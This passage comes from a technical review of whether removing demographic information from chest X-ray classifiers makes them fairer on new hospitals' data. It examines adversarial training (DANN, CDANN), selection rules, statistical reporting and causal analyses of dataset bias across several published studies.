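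The study compared each rule's choice with that of an "oracle", which uses the outside data to pick the model with the smallest gap there. If the oracle's model has a gap of 2 points and the rule's model has a gap of 7, the rule's gap is 5 points larger than the oracle's in that setting. The smallest of many measured gaps is often partly due to chance, so this comparison exaggerates how much a better rule could achieve, but it affects all the rules equally.

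Selecting the model from whose representations a probe could predict the demographic attribute least well led to smaller fairness gaps on external data than selecting the model with the smallest gap on in-distribution data. This was true whether the probe was judged by accuracy or AUROC. The researchers then compared algorithms, using the model with the smallest in-distribution gap from each. DANN ranked first, with the smallest average increase in the external fairness gap relative to the oracle.

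The paper shows the size of DANN's lead and CDANN's result only in a box plot. The text gives a P value for DANN against standard training but no numbers for CDANN. In an MIT News report on the work, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton describes adversarial models as only "slightly" fairer on new patients than models trained to help the worst-served group.

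The P values are very small (1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against standard training), but they do not measure the size of the advantage. With 42 results for each algorithm, an exact version of the team's test could not give a P value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if every DANN result were better than every standard one. The team must have applied the test to a larger set of values, evidently the 1,000 averages they computed for each method by bootstrap resampling.

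More resampling makes such a P value smaller without adding evidence. With 10,000 resamples instead of 1,000, the same difference would give a value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Assuming 1,000 bootstrap averages per method, the published values can be converted into a more useful measure of how often a random average for one method beats a random one for the other.

| Comparison | Published P value | How often the first has the smaller gap |
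|---|---|---|
| DANN against standard training | 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 80% |
| Lowest probe accuracy against smallest home gap | 9.60 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 76% |
| Lowest probe AUROC against smallest home gap | 1.95 × 10⁻¹² | 59% |

Two equally good methods would score 50 percent on average, but chance could easily produce a score of 80. If the two averages were independent, 80 percent would correspond to a one-sided P value of about 0.2. Comparing the methods within each setting might give a stronger result, because some settings are harder for every method. But the published figures at most suggest that DANN is better, and they put the rule based on the probe's AUROC barely ahead of the rule it was meant to replace.

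The 42 settings also overlap, and 16 of them use CheXpert. CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race, so all the evidence on racial gaps in new hospitals comes from Stanford, where CheXpert was collected. The Vietnamese collection has only about 44 images of a collapsed lung, too few to measure a gap between age groups.

Yang and colleagues conclude that removing demographic information may be the key to models that stay fair outside their training setting. Their comparison of algorithms does not test this directly, because they chose each DANN model for its small fairness gap within the training setting, not for how little demographic information could be decoded from its representations. Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments also suggest that DANN can change a model's gaps while removing little group information. The comparison of selection rules tests the claim more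 directly, but the models with the lowest decodability may be mostly DANN and CDANN models. If so, the two comparisons partly rely on the same evidence.

In an earlier workshop paper, *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* (2023), the team drew a more skeptical conclusion from similar experiments. They reported in the abstract that fairness often fails to transfer, and questioned whether removing the shortcuts helps at all.

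### Why the earlier X-ray study looked worse

The in-distribution result seems to contradict the 2022 study by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, in which an adversary either left the gaps between groups largely unchanged or lowered AUROC in every group. The two studies share two authors and a main dataset, so differences in the patients are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

The selection rule explains more of the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings by worst-group AUROC, which favours a weak adversary. Yang and colleagues used the same rule to pick their best standard models, but they based their claim about closing gaps on the Pareto front of all the models they trained, which marks the smallest gap that any model achieved at each level of AUROC. The front shows that some models offer a good compromise, but a developer who followed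 a common selection rule would get results like those in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 study. With 36 DANN models for each task and attribute, the best may also have done well partly by chance.

Zhang and colleagues judged methods largely by AUROC within groups, whereas Yang and colleagues focused on one error rate at one threshold. The gap in that error rate can shrink even if the model gets no better at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones. Suppose a model misses 40 percent of ill patients in one group and 20 percent in the other, and scores in both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation reduces these rates to 10.5 and 3.3 percent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 7. AUROC does not change, but false alarms increase.

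Yang and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 score for each combination of dataset, task, algorithm and attribute, instead of setting thresholds freely. An adversary that changes the distribution of scores also moves this threshold, so part of its effect on the gap may come from the new threshold and not from the representation.

These differences don't fully resolve the conflict, because Yang and colleagues also found good compromises when they used worst-group AUROC. Some of the remaining conflict may come from the form of the adversary, which received the risk score and the true outcome in the 2022 study but acts on the representation in DANN and CDANN. Yang and colleagues also warn that enforcing equal error rates often levels down performance, and they cite the 2022 study.

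Jones and colleagues offer a more general explanation of such contradictions. They argue that results depend on the kind of bias in a dataset, and prove that fair representation learning has fundamental limits when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The proof concerns how well a model performs. It is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that fairness gaps can close on such data, because a gap can shrink without predictions improving for anyone.

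### Later tests and one direct intervention

The follow-up studies below test parts of the argument, but none repeats the comparison of DANN and CDANN across five outside collections. The closest precedent is an earlier benchmark, MEDFAIR, in which Zong and colleagues included three adversarial methods, but not DANN or CDANN. They also tested models outside the training population and again found no significant improvement in fairness over standard training. Their tests could easily have missed a modest advantage like the one in the table above.

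DANN's first place in new hospitals is surprising if, as Parikh and colleagues argue, CDANN's target should transfer better than DANN's when base rates change. Base rates do vary here, with the share of images without disease ranging from 10.0 percent in CheXpert to 53.8 percent in one of the Maryland collections. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier benefits came from incomplete removal of group information, but their X-ray experiments use only CheXpert, so the experiments don't show why DANN did well elsewhere.

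Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, come closer to testing whether decodable group information causes the gaps it correlates with. They trained disease classifiers on fixed representations of CheXpert images from three foundation models, before and after using LEACE to erase sex, race and age together. The encoder and the training procedure stayed the same, so only the erasure could explain a consistent change. The erasure reduced the age gap in the rate at which the classifiers called ill patients healthy, the same measure that Yang and colleagues used.

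This is stronger evidence than a correlation that linearly decodable age information contributes to the age gap. It doesn't show that the information was a harmful shortcut, because age also helps to predict disease in CheXpert, where 20.5 percent of images from the youngest adults show no disease, compared with 3.7 percent from the oldest. Erasing age should narrow the age gap even in a perfectly calibrated classifier, but would make the classifier less well calibrated. Askari and Golnari also used the test patients' demographic labels to calculate the erasure, and tested it on patients from the same hospital.

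## Why removal helps in some datasets and not in others

Erasing age from a representation can narrow the gap between age groups even if the model never used age in a harmful way. To predict the effect of removal in a given dataset, we need to know whether the representation encodes the attribute, whether the predictions depend on it, and whether that dependence causes errors among the patients the model will be used on.

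### Encoding, dependence and shortcuts

A model can encode an attribute that its predictions don't depend on. Suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, drawn from the same normal distribution. Their sum, z₁ + z₂, indicates disease, and their difference, z₁ − z₂, indicates the group. A probe can identify every patient's group by subtracting the numbers, but the prediction head adds them, and the sum carries no information about the difference.

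Correct predictions can also depend on an attribute. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is twice as common in ill people as in healthy people in both groups, whose base rates of illness are 20 and 60 percent. Among patients with the shadow, 33 percent are then ill in group 1 and 75 percent in group 2. A model that can identify the group can predict both risks correctly.

The same dependence becomes a shortcut at a second hospital, where 40 percent of each group are ill. The correct risk there is 57 percent for everyone with the shadow, so the model underestimates the risk in group 1 and overestimates it in group 2. A model trained on the original data with only the shadow as input would have learned a risk of 57 percent, which is correct for both groups at the second hospital but wrong for both at the first.

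### Race in networks that never learned about it

Probes measure only whether a network's representation encodes group information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that this reveals little about whether the network uses that information. They probed four frozen networks of the same design for race, using CheXpert images. The table gives the probes' AUROCs.

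| What the network had learned before | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Training a network to predict disease barely improved a probe's ability to predict race from its features. The probe did as well with features from a network trained only on everyday photographs, because general-purpose image features preserve information about race.

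Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. Compared with the disease network, this raised the AUROC for race by about 0.17 and for sex by about 0.07, but hardly changed the AUROCs for disease. The main directions that separated the sexes in the representation also differed from the one that separated ill from healthy patients. These results suggest that race and sex contributed little to the diagnoses, although Glocker and colleagues warn that such an inspection can miss weak links.

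Differences between the patients explained some of the gaps. At a fixed threshold, the CheXpert model wrongly declared 23 percent of ill Black patients free of disease, compared with 20 percent of ill White patients. When the team resampled the test set to match the racial groups in age and disease rates, both figures were 20 percent. Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than the others, so matching the ages probably accounted for much of this change. Even after resampling, however, the model found only 72 percent of Black patients' effusions, compared with 78 percent of White patients'.

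### Changing the encoding on purpose

A more direct test is to vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether its fairness changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this with the gradient from a second head that predicts age. Reversing the gradient, as in DANN, hides age, while passing it on unchanged strengthens the encoding of age. They trained 125 models, five at each of 25 settings. For each model, they measured how well a probe could estimate age and how strongly the true and false positive rates varied with age, which they call separation.

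Effusion detectors were trained on a public collection of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and on two altered versions of it. In the table, a positive correlation means that models that encoded age more strongly were less fair.

| Training data | Average age difference, ill minus healthy | Correlation of encoding with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | About 0 years | −0.12 (not significant) |
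| Original | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11 years | 0.67 |

In the biased version, reversing the gradient roughly halved the unfairness and lowered AUROC only slightly. It could not help in the balanced version, where encoding age did no harm. Among models whose probes estimated age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6 percent per decade of age after balanced training and by 47 percent per decade after biased training. The correlation that Yang and colleagues found between decodability and subgroup gaps therefore cannot be used to compare datasets.

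Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut through race in models that detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert, with a correlation of 0.47 between a model's unfairness and how strongly it encoded race. Some of these models were fairer than the original and just as accurate. In their counterexample, a model for skin conditions encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but the correlation between unfairness and the encoding of age was only 0.18 (p = 0.07). They conclude that a shortcut is not the main cause of this unfairness and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different at different ages. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they count as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

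### Twenty-four attributes in frozen models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured encoding, dependence and subgroup gaps in the same models in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR, linked to the patients' hospital records. They studied 24 patient attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 diagnoses, such as heart failure. The models had to detect ten findings, including an enlarged heart and pneumonia. The team studied nine foundation models but removed attributes from only six, because the other three had been trained on MIMIC-CXR images.

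They measured dependence in three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the frozen representation to detect a finding, and record its AUROC.
2. Predict every number in the representation from the attribute by linear regression, and subtract the prediction. For a yes-or-no attribute, this amounts to subtracting each group's average.
3. Train a new linear classifier on what is left, and record how much AUROC it has lost.

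The table shows averages over the six models and ten findings. The probe's score for age is the share of the variation in age that it explains.

| Attribute | Probe score (AUROC) | AUROC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.78 | 0.015 |
| Age | 56% of variation | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.71 | 0.011 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
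| Sex | 0.94 | Under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to decode and among the least important for the findings. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding, measured by the odds ratio, accounted for 51 percent of the variation in the losses. How well a probe could decode the attribute added less than one percentage point to that. The choice of model made no detectable difference, and the order of the attributes was almost the same in all six.

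The small losses for sex and race are more informative than the larger ones. When an attribute and a finding are associated, subtracting the attribute also removes part of the finding, as in He and colleagues' tests of LEACE. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect, so removing information about heart failure must make both harder to detect. Kim and colleagues accordingly describe their measure as one of association, not causation. But association does not fully explain the losses, because race and age had nearly the same average association with the findings, yet removing age caused a loss eight times as large.

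The AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups averaged 0.069, which Kim and colleagues calculated was 30 to 75 times the loss in overall AUROC from removing race. This ratio doesn't show whether removing race narrows the gap, because removal could help one group and harm another without changing the overall AUROC. When they tested this directly, removing race barely changed the gap, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation as well widened it to 0.079.

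However, the method is unlikely to change this gap, because subtracting the same amount from everyone in a group leaves the order of their scores unchanged, and the AUROC within a group depends only on that order. The gap could therefore change only if retraining gave the classifier different weights. Error rates at a fixed threshold do change when a group's scores shift, which may be one reason Askari and Golnari's erasure narrowed an age gap in error rates. Some of the 0.069 gap may also be due to chance, because it is the difference between the best and worst of four groups in each test. Averaged over the tests, the four groups' AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

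The removal was also only linear. A neural network could still identify sex and race from what was left, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91, so a more complex prediction head might have used that information. The encoders were frozen, whereas DANN changes the encoder. All the patients came from one Boston hospital, where portable machines had taken 60 percent of the images. A smaller check on images from Stanford showed the same pattern for race but did not cover diagnoses, which the Stanford data lack.

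### Three sources of bias in a dataset

Whether a model's dependence on an attribute misleads it depends on how the data arose. Jones and colleagues analyse this with a causal model. They distinguish the disease itself, here called D, from the recorded outcome Y, which may be wrong. They also divide the image into the features that the disease causes, X_D, and the features that the group causes, X_A. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if the group features add nothing to the disease features:

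P(Y | X_D) = P(Y | X_D, X_A)

Three differences between groups can break this equation. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a medical example of each:

- **Presentation:** the same disease looks different, so P(X_D | D, A) varies with the group. One region's doctors may refer patients for ultrasound later than another's, so the disease is more advanced when the scan takes place.
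- **Prevalence:** base rates differ, so P(D | A) varies. Unequal access to healthcare may make a disease more common among patients of one race.
- **Annotation:** the labelling differs, so P(Y | D, A) varies. A language model that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports may make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

"Biased" is a technical term here, since a difference in base rates may be biological. The same data can fit opposing causal explanations, and a method that is right under one will be wrong under another. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem. In the earlier example, no one can tell from the first hospital's images whether group 2's base rate of 60 percent comes from biology or from a local referral policy.

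### A proof that removal is futile on familiar data

Jones and colleagues use this model to prove that removal cannot do all that its supporters want when the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. They call removal effective if it eliminates group information that standard training would have encoded:

I(A; Z_standard) > I(A; Z_fair) = 0, in the training data

They call it harmless if the resulting representation still contains everything the image reveals about the outcome:

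I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y; X_D, X_A), in the test data

The proof has three steps:

1. Standard training keeps the features that help to predict the outcome and ignores the rest. It therefore encodes group features only if they add something to the disease features, so removal can be effective only if the training data are biased.
2. A representation that is independent of the group cannot use the group features. It loses nothing only if those features add nothing to the disease features in the test data, so removal can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
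3. If the two datasets have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

In the shadow example, hiding the group at the first hospital replaces two correct risks, 33 and 75 percent, with an incorrect 57 percent. Zhao and Gordon's bound gives a minimum for such losses in accuracy when base rates differ. The new proof covers all three kinds of bias but doesn't give a minimum.

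### The premises of the proof

Step 1 assumes that standard training ignores irrelevant features. This is reasonable with unlimited data and an ideal training procedure, but real networks do not behave this way. The disease network of Glocker and colleagues encoded as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs, so it had evidently not discarded the information about race that it did not need. If a network encodes irrelevant group information and the data are unbiased, an adversary can remove that information without lowering accuracy.

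Step 2 also depends on a stronger premise than it seems to. A representation can use group features and still be independent of the group, as Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell showed with an artificial example. Suppose the brightness of a lung region rises by one unit with disease and by another unit in women, whose breast tissue overlaps it, and that the disease is equally common in both sexes. If a network stored the brightness and the patient's sex separately, a probe would easily find the sex. The network could instead subtract the effect of sex from the brightness. Computing this corrected value requires the patient's sex, but the value reveals nothing about it and keeps all the image's information about the disease. Removal would then be effective and harmless, even if the training and test populations were identical.

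A weaker conclusion holds despite both objections. No representation can contain more information about the outcome than the image it comes from, so removal cannot improve on the best possible standard model when the test data match the training data. In some cases removal may not make predictions worse, but it can improve them only if standard training has fallen short of that model.

### Removal as protection against overfitting

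Standard training falls short when data are limited, because a network can mistake chance patterns in the training images for signs of disease. Jones and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that removal might then act as a regulariser, a constraint that prevents a model from fitting such patterns. They doubt that this matters for large networks trained on large datasets. But a dataset of several hundred thousand X-rays may contain only a few hundred images of a given disease from a small group, and fairness methods are meant to help patients in such groups.

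Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, had already worked out the benefit for linear models. Their results concern the case in which the group is irrelevant to the outcome. Let g be the largest value that an image's features can take along the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and r the largest value in all other directions. With n training images and weights of total size at most w, a standard limit on how much a model can overfit is

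w√(r² + g²)/√n

If training forces the groups' average scores to be equal, the model can no longer use the group direction, and the limit falls to

wr/√n

If g and r are equal, removing the group direction tightens the limit as much as doubling the number of images. The limit caps overfitting and doesn't predict the error, but it suggests that removal helps most when the group is highly visible and irrelevant.

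Makar and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite pictures with either water or land in the background. In one version, the background was unrelated to the type of bird, so it offered no shortcut. Networks penalized for representing the two backgrounds differently still outperformed the alternatives, including on new pictures from the same mixture. Mogharabin and colleagues likewise report that KINDER improved both fairness and performance on data ranging from hospital records to photographs of faces.

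If removal helps by reducing overfitting, partial removal should work better than full removal when group and outcome are related. A weak penalty mainly suppresses chance patterns, while a strong one also removes features that predict the disease. This would fit the X-ray results of Parikh and colleagues, where moderate alignment left smaller gaps than the strongest setting.

### How easily the image reveals the group

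The effect of a biased dataset also depends on how visible the group is. Jones and Glocker write a network's best prediction as an average over groups, weighted by how likely the image makes each group:

P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

If a person's group can be predicted from the image, the network can learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, it applies the same mixture of those rules to everyone.

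Removing group information can help when one group's labels are less accurate, because correct labels in the other group partly offset the errors. Suppose two groups are equally large, and annotators have recorded a quarter of the ill people in one of them as healthy. Among patients whose images imply a 60 percent risk, only 45 percent of those in the mislabelled group have a positive record. A network that uses group information learns this lower figure and, at a threshold of 50 percent, flags none of them. A network without group information learns the average across both groups, 52.5 percent, and flags these patients in both.

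Jones and Glocker describe a 2023 experiment that tested this prediction on eleven dataset-attribute pairs. Networks trained to predict sex reached an AUROC of 0.64 on retinal photographs, 0.72 on skin photographs and 0.99 on the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. The team then relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the altered labels and tested them against the original ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly in the five pairs where the AUROC for predicting the group was below 0.9. In pairs above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the easier it was to predict.

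### The results of 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues used the same eleven pairs to test removal itself. They left one group's training images unchanged and altered the other's in three ways, each of which affected half of its ill patients:

- for presentation bias, they blurred the images,
- for prevalence bias, they deleted the images,
- for annotation bias, they changed the labels to "healthy".

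They then compared standard training with Learning Not to Learn, the adversarial method from the MEDFAIR benchmark, and with CFair, which aims for class-conditional invariance. They ran each of the three methods five times on four versions of each dataset, including the unaltered one, for a total of 660 training runs. The test images were always unaltered.

When the training images were unaltered too, the adversarial method never clearly improved accuracy in either group and sometimes reduced it, especially where the group was hard to recognise. The futility proof does not predict this pattern, because Jones and colleagues treat the unaltered data as unbiased, and removing irrelevant information from unbiased data should not reduce accuracy. They suggest that where group information is faint, it may be hard to separate from the signs of disease, so adversarial training damages both.

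With altered training images, the adversarial method raised accuracy for the altered group under presentation bias, but only when the image clearly revealed the group. It brought little benefit under prevalence or annotation bias. When groups were hard to recognise, it made predictions substantially worse for both groups, whatever the bias. CFair showed the same trends.

The success under presentation bias may be partly due to how the team created the bias. Only ill patients in one group had blurred images, so blur predicted the disease in training, but the test images had no blur. Blur also identified the group, so adversarial training would push the model to suppress it. Unlike the blur, a real difference between groups in how a disease looks would still be present in images from another hospital.

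Visibility may also not be what drives the trend. All six pairs in which the AUROC for the group exceeded 0.9 were chest X-rays, and all five below it were photographs of skin or the retina. The X-ray collections are also far larger, so the type of image or the amount of data could explain the trend instead. The team also used a single adversary weight per method for all eleven pairs, and a weight that suits X-rays may be too strong for a few hundred retinal photographs. When they chose the weights, they checked that the adversary's accuracy stayed low, but this does not show that the group information was gone.

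### Matching the invariance to the bias

The causal model shows which target is compatible with keeping all the disease features. If a dataset has only one of the three biases, the disease features satisfy the following without any help from an adversary:

| Source of bias | Same distribution in every group? | Same distribution among people with the same recorded outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | No | Yes |
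| Annotation | Yes | No |
| Presentation | No | No |

The first row shows why CDANN suits data in which only base rates differ. When only the labelling is unequal, the disease itself is equally common in each group, so DANN's target is compatible with the data, whereas CDANN would compare people whose recorded outcomes mean different things. Under presentation bias, both methods push the encoder to change the disease features. This is desirable if the difference between groups is an artefact such as blur, but harmful if one group's disease is really more advanced.

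Other causal work supports the first row. Makar and colleagues credit Veitch and colleagues (2021) with showing that a class-conditional penalty is the consistent choice when the outcome causes the features in the image. Jones and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Makar and D'Amour, which finds that fairness and robustness to new populations can coincide under some assumptions about the causal structure.

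Reweighting can also reconcile DANN's target with unequal base rates. Makar and colleagues give each person with outcome y in group a the weight

P(Y = y) × P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

In the two-group example, ill people get a weight of 2 in group 1 and 0.67 in group 2, and healthy people get 0.75 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2. Both groups then have a base rate of 40 percent.

An experiment on CheXpert deliberately made sex a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. In the training data, 90 percent of the women had pneumonia and 90 percent of the men did not. To remove information about sex, the model was trained with a penalty on the difference between the two groups' representations rather than with an adversary. The table gives AUROCs for pneumonia.

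| Training method | Test data with the same shortcut | Test data without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Class-conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Makar and colleagues found that combining reweighting with the penalty did best without the shortcut. But the standard model is a poor baseline. Because 30 percent of the training patients had pneumonia, guessing that every woman has it would give an AUROC of 0.86 on data with the shortcut, well above the standard model's 0.71. Reweighting alone is a better baseline. Adding the penalty to it raised the AUROC by 0.06 when the shortcut disappeared and lowered it by 0.01 when the shortcut remained. The penalty therefore did not help on X-rays with the shortcut, although it had helped on bird pictures with the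 shortcut.

In theory, the class-conditional penalty should also have suited this dataset. Makar and colleagues suspect that it did worse because it needs separate comparisons for ill and healthy patients, and small training batches contain too few of each. Jones and colleagues also found that methods helped less than they should in theory, with CFair bringing little benefit under prevalence bias and the marginal adversary bringing little under annotation bias.

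### When the attribute is a cause of the disease

Some attributes do change a person's risk. Brown and colleagues mention that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. If such a difference holds wherever the model is used, removing the attribute makes the risk estimates worse, as it did for patients with the shadow at the first hospital.

Even when an attribute is a real cause of the outcome, a model can rely on it too much. A network might give so much weight to the rarity of breast cancer in men that it ignores a visible tumour. Brown and colleagues therefore count dependence on a real cause as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Checking calibration within each group can also help detect the problem. If 15 percent of the men with a predicted risk of 5 percent turn out to have cancer, the model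 is underestimating men's risk, and too much reliance on sex is a likely reason. The remedy is to correct how the model uses sex, because removing that information would also discard the real difference in risk between men and women.

Calibration does not show whether a stable difference is fair. Jones and Glocker define the fairest model as the one that performs best on data with all unfair causal pathways removed, even if such data are only hypothetical. They count higher prevalence caused by unequal access to healthcare as an unfair pathway. But if poor access has made more people in group 2 ill, a model that ignores the group will estimate a 57 percent risk for group 2 patients with the shadow when their actual risk is 75 percent, and a hospital that treats only patients above 60 percent will turn them away.
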